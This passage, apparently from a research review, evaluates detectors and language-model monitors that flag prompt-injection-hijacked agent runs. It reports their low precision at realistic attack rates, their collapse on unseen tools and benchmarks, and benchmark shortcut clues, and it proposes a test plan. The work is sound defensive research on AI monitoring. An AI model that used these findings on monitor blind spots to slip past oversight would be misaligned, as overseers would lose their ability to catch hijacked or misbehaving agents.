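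The problem also arises when detecting ordinary failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector for agents that give up on a task without raising an error. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision was 0.25 when 5% of runs failed and 0.06 when 1% did. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first. That seems right for hijacked runs too, since a detector that raises many false alerts may still rank the runs usefully.

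### Which harmless runs are in the test

The figure of 0.076 also depends on the runs that weren't hijacked. In the test, 600 of these were ordinary and 225 were legitimate but suspicious-looking. The combined model flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the suspicious-looking ones. With the same attack rate, recall and threshold, its precision would be:

| Runs that were not hijacked | Precision |
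|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.117 |
| The test's own mixture | 0.076 |
| Suspicious-looking only | 0.039 |

The choice of harmless runs therefore changes the result threefold. A company whose agents often handle audit requests and security notices should expect a figure near the lower end. The model also flagged 21.8% of the runs where the agent refused an injected instruction. The researchers scored these separately, but an operator who receives many unsuccessful attacks would have to include them.

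### Tools the detector has not seen

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also appeared in the training data. In the standard AgentDrift test it is 100%. To lower it without changing anything else, Abbasi and colleagues hid some tool names from the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC at full coverage | AUROC at zero coverage | False positives at full coverage | False positives at zero coverage |
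|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence, with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ranking of the three original models reverses near 50% coverage, so an operator who replaces about half of an agent's tools may be better off with the simplest model.

The sequence model fails because it represents all unknown tools with a single symbol that never appears in the training runs. It therefore never learns a useful meaning for the symbol, which pushes the score strongly towards "hijacked" when it appears in a test run. The combined model has a similar problem. If it recognises no tools, all its tool counts are zero, and it treats this rare combination as evidence of an attack.

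Dropout largely repairs the reversal. During training, each tool name had a 20% chance of being replaced with the unknown symbol, so the model had to learn to work without the name. This did not reduce performance at full coverage. At zero coverage, the model trained with dropout ranked runs about as well as the combined model, but less well than the behavioural one.

The researchers also left out a whole domain, such as banking, during training. This is an extreme test because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common. The step-embedding model still ranked runs well, with an AUROC of at least 0.904 in every domain, because it treats a new tool name as ordinary text. But with its old threshold, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in one domain, and its recall fell to 34.5% in another. A detector can therefore rank runs well on new tools and still produce unusable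 alerts.

It is unclear how common the reversals are outside AgentDrift. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the combined model did not consistently score below the behavioural one.

### Moving to another benchmark

To test transfer, the researchers applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to 2,294 hijacked and 392 ordinary AgentDojo runs. Tool coverage was only 7.5%. As a control, they trained the same types of model on AgentDojo runs and tested them on different AgentDojo tasks.

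| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance level on AgentDojo. In the control, the step-embedding and text models were nearly perfect after training on AgentDojo runs, so these runs can be classified. What the detectors learned from AgentDrift didn't carry over to them.

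The language-model monitor did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. A plausible explanation is that serving the user's request means the same thing in both benchmarks. The experiment can't confirm this, because the benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, tasks and definition of a hijacked run. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

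Even so, most of the monitor's alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the ordinary ones, for a precision of 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of the ordinary runs, and its precision was 0.320 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.59). But on AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was 0.054. An operator can't assume that a false-positive rate from one set of runs will apply to another, even for a monitor that needs no training.

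### Clues that exist only in the benchmark

The text model was nearly perfect on each benchmark it was trained on because both benchmarks contain clues that have little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift, each category of run has its own stock phrases. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training runs but in 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the ordinary ones. Searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but it flags 95% of the runs in which the attack failed.

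AgentDrift has other patterns of this kind. Each run is set in an invented "world" with a named user, company and contacts, and most worlds appear in only one category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a predictor that looks up a test run's world in the training data and guesses that world's most common category. It correctly identified whether a run was hijacked in 86.1% of cases, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "not hijacked".

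Overlap between the training and test data probably isn't the main reason for the high scores. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the worlds in the two sets separate, no detector became clearly worse. Removing names from the text also hardly affected the text model, so its accuracy seems to come from many small differences in wording.

These clues also cast doubt on DriftNet's results. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift tasks that did not occur in training. The reimplementation reached a similar F1 of 0.973 but ranked AgentDojo runs no better than chance. Strictly separating training and test tasks doesn't remove the clues if the same generator produced all the runs.

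A language-model monitor can also be sensitive to how a benchmark presents its data. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) replaced the tool names in 64 AgentDojo steps with meaningless ones but kept the descriptions and arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate rose by 11.5 percentage points, and all the additional blocked steps were safe. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions hardly changed, so the effect depends on the model.

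### A test plan

1. Run simple baselines. These should include run length, a word-frequency model, a table of how often each tool occurs in harmful runs, and the rule that flags every run. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), the best neural network for graphs had an AUROC of 0.917 on one dataset. Plain logistic regression matched it and a tree-based classifier reached 0.975. If a simple model does as well as a complex one, there is no evidence that the complex one benefits from the structure of the run.

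2. Split the data by task and then by tool. The same study tested a detector that used tool names, hashed arguments and response lengths. Its AUROC was 0.898 when runs of the same task could appear in both training and test data, but 0.640 when they couldn't. On AgentDrift, splitting by task made almost no difference, because every task in a domain uses the same tools. A split by tool is therefore a separate test. Demirkiran and Ernstberger show why it matters with a table that only stores the usual label of each tool. Its F1 on AgentDojo steps was 0.901 with all domains in training and 0.495 on a domain left out of training. Each result should include the tool coverage.

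3. Test on a second source of data. For classifiers of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when a whole dataset was missing from training. Even a small change of source can matter. Naagarajan and Streif replaced the language model that played the customer in their test conversations, and a text-based detector fell from 0.805 to 0.547. If a detector fails on the second source, training the same kind of detector there can show whether its inputs are uninformative or it learned the wrong thing.

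4. Fix the threshold before looking at the test results. *Skynet* (2026) sets its threshold on harmless training runs, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%, and the rate on new harmless runs was 0.89%. At a 2% attack rate, that would mean about nine false alerts per 1,000 runs. The operator should then check the alert rate on local runs. Lowering or raising the threshold later may not help much: 11 of the 12 hijacked runs that DriftNet missed had a predicted probability below 0.12, and 12 of its 14 false alarms had one above 0.99.

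5. Calculate precision at realistic attack rates, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. It should be possible to see the false-positive rate for ordinary runs, suspicious-looking runs and failed attacks separately. The calculation should also count runs if the operator reviews runs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that one detector's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when each interaction, not each step, had equal weight, because harmful interactions had more steps.

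6. Score phase boundaries, deviations and alarms separately, since a method can be good at one and useless for the others.

Process mining has had similar problems with its tests. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) examined five event logs that researchers often use to test next-activity prediction. In every log, over 80% of the partial traces in the test data also occurred in the training data. A table of the most common continuations did almost as well as a modern neural network.

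This plan doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector, though an attacker can influence some of the features that detectors use. Abbasi and colleagues did not test such attackers, and only one of the eleven evaluations they reviewed did.

### Scoring phases, deviations and alarms

For phases, *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) describes two kinds of score, a boundary F1 with a margin of error and the overlap between predicted and human segments. Both lose information. With a margin of three calls, a cut in the right place scores the same as one three calls late. *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (2025) shows that a common overlap score can also be identical for two very different segmentations. It makes sense to report both scores, along with the typical distance in calls between predicted and human boundaries.

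For deviations, the test should check whether the method found the right step as well as the right run. It also needs a baseline, because the step labelled as the error is often in a predictable place. In three of Naagarajan and Streif's sets of failed customer-service runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested on these sets did better. In most of the failures, the agent had given up, so the labelling convention put the error at or near the end.

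The researchers also replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had made the task impossible, and found one in only 66. On failures with such an action, the last-step rule performed close to chance. It is therefore useful to report how much a detector improves on the best rule that uses only the step's position, and to report results separately for errors that replay can confirm.

*CHASM* (2026) assigns each sequence one of four outcomes based on its first alarm. Suppose an agent's behaviour changes at call 30, and the operator can still act on an alarm within ten calls. A first alarm at call 22 is false, one at call 36 is correct, and one at call 45 is late. If there is no alarm, the detector missed the change. Reporting the share of sequences with each outcome prevents a detector from looking fast just because it misses the difficult changes.

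Point adjustment, a widely used scoring method, can overrate a detector because it gives credit for an entire abnormal stretch if the detector flags any point in it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced an earlier finding that random scores can do very well under this rule, with an F1 of 0.89.

Lyu also shows that repeated attempts can inflate scores even on better measures. On 250 time series, the best of 11 random detectors came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on about a quarter of the series. With the area under the precision-recall curve, even the best of 41 random detectors came that close on only 8% of the series. Analysts who try several random seeds or settings should report how many they tried, and should prefer a measure based on precision and recall when the events are rare.
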